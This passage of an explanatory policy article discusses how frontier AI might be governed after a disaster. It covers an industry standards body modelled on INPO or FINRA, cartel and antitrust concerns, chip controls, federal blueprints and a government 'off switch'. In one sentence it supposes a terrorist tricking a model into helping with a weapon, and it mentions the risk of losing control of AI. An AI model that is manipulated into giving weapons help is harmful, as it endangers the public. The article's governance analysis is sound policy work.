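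Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA has more formal power than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA and a government agency oversees it.

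A body like INPO would be easier to organise with only a few companies, but harder to staff. INPO could borrow inspectors from dozens of utilities, most of which had local monopolies and did not compete. AI companies do compete, and Victor expects few of them to lend key employees or risk their intellectual property. He would instead hire worried engineers as permanent staff, although they might struggle to keep up with systems they no longer helped to build.

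AI companies also depend less on a shared reputation than the utilities did. After Three Mile Island, a utility could lose its reactors because of someone else's accident. A customer who distrusts one AI company can switch to another, so a scandal at one may help its rivals. Newcomers may feel even less need to join a body like INPO. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), no advanced reactor company joined INPO until July 2026.

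Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Bhardwaj concedes that companies could use safety rules to slow smaller rivals or avoid binding regulation. Under antitrust law, companies could defend sharing incident reports more easily than jointly delaying products, which would probably require permission from Congress.

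The lack of a credible regulator seems the most serious problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports the argument that INPO's system depends on a permanent threat of tougher regulation. Claims Journal reported that when a commission considered a version of INPO for the oil industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman wanted it only in addition to strong federal regulation. The oil industry then put its new safety centre inside its main lobbying group.

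Victor thinks the American government has lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI, whoever is president. The order that took two Anthropic models out of use in June suggests the government has more power than he thinks, but companies cannot plan around such an unpredictable threat.

According to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*, Google proposes an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would check the most advanced models before release. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. Google's proposed body would probably have real authority only if Congress passed a law, but self-regulation is supposed to make such a law unnecessary.

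### How AI differs from the historical cases

| Difference | Effect on a strong response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy a released model | Less likely | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| AI has many uses | Less likely for general limits | Many industries and armies would resist losing it, though rules for one use are easier |
| The technology changes quickly | Less likely to last | A rule could become obsolete within ten years |
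| Engineers often cannot explain failures | Less likely | A dispute about the cause is harder to settle |
| The United States and China are rivals | Less likely | Each fears that limits would help the other |
| A few companies make the best models and chips | More likely | A regulator has fewer companies to watch |
| Some executives want regulation | More likely, but perhaps weaker | They can shape the rules to suit themselves |
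| Several detailed proposals already exist | More likely, and faster | Legislators would not have to start from nothing |

Control over chips could be especially useful internationally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests keeping rule-breaking companies from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips, and using access to chips to persuade countries to join an agreement. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol gain members in a similar way. Chip controls would work less well if China could make enough advanced chips itself, or if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer of them.

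Many proposals already exist. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three states with laws on frontier AI safety and notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint and mentions a draft law that Obernolte and Trahan released the same week in June. But the dispute over state laws could block an agreement.

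### Responses that could make matters worse

A government might use an AI disaster to justify something it already wanted to do. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to the invasion of Iraq after September 2001, but also suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. If the disaster had revealed a different danger, the ban would not target that danger, but it could still last, as the American drug law of 1962 has.

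Companies might also argue that the solution is more capable AI. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a weapon, the model's developer could say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. That might be true, but a more capable model could do more damage if it failed in some other way.

The US government could also respond by taking over AI development and racing to stay ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think this would reduce misuse because fewer people would have the best models, but would leave a high risk of war or of losing control of AI. Their institute favours halting frontier development, so they are not neutral, but Tan's model gives an independent reason to worry about a race between governments.

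Harsh punishment could also lead companies to hide incidents, and complete immunity would remove much of their reason to prevent failures. Limited immunity, like that in aviation's reporting system, would suit AI better than either.

### What each side would prepare

Optimists who draw on Three Mile Island recommend allying with people worried about jobs or discrimination, and preparing technically sound proposals before an accident. They also advise working directly with AI companies, which may be able to change their practices before Congress passes a law. ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for the safety plans that developers publish.

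Sceptics would start persuading the public now, without waiting for a disaster. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they decide to. This would include monitoring the chips used for training, and planning how to limit the immediate harm from an incident and learn the right lessons from it. A government could build much of this without first agreeing that a halt was necessary.
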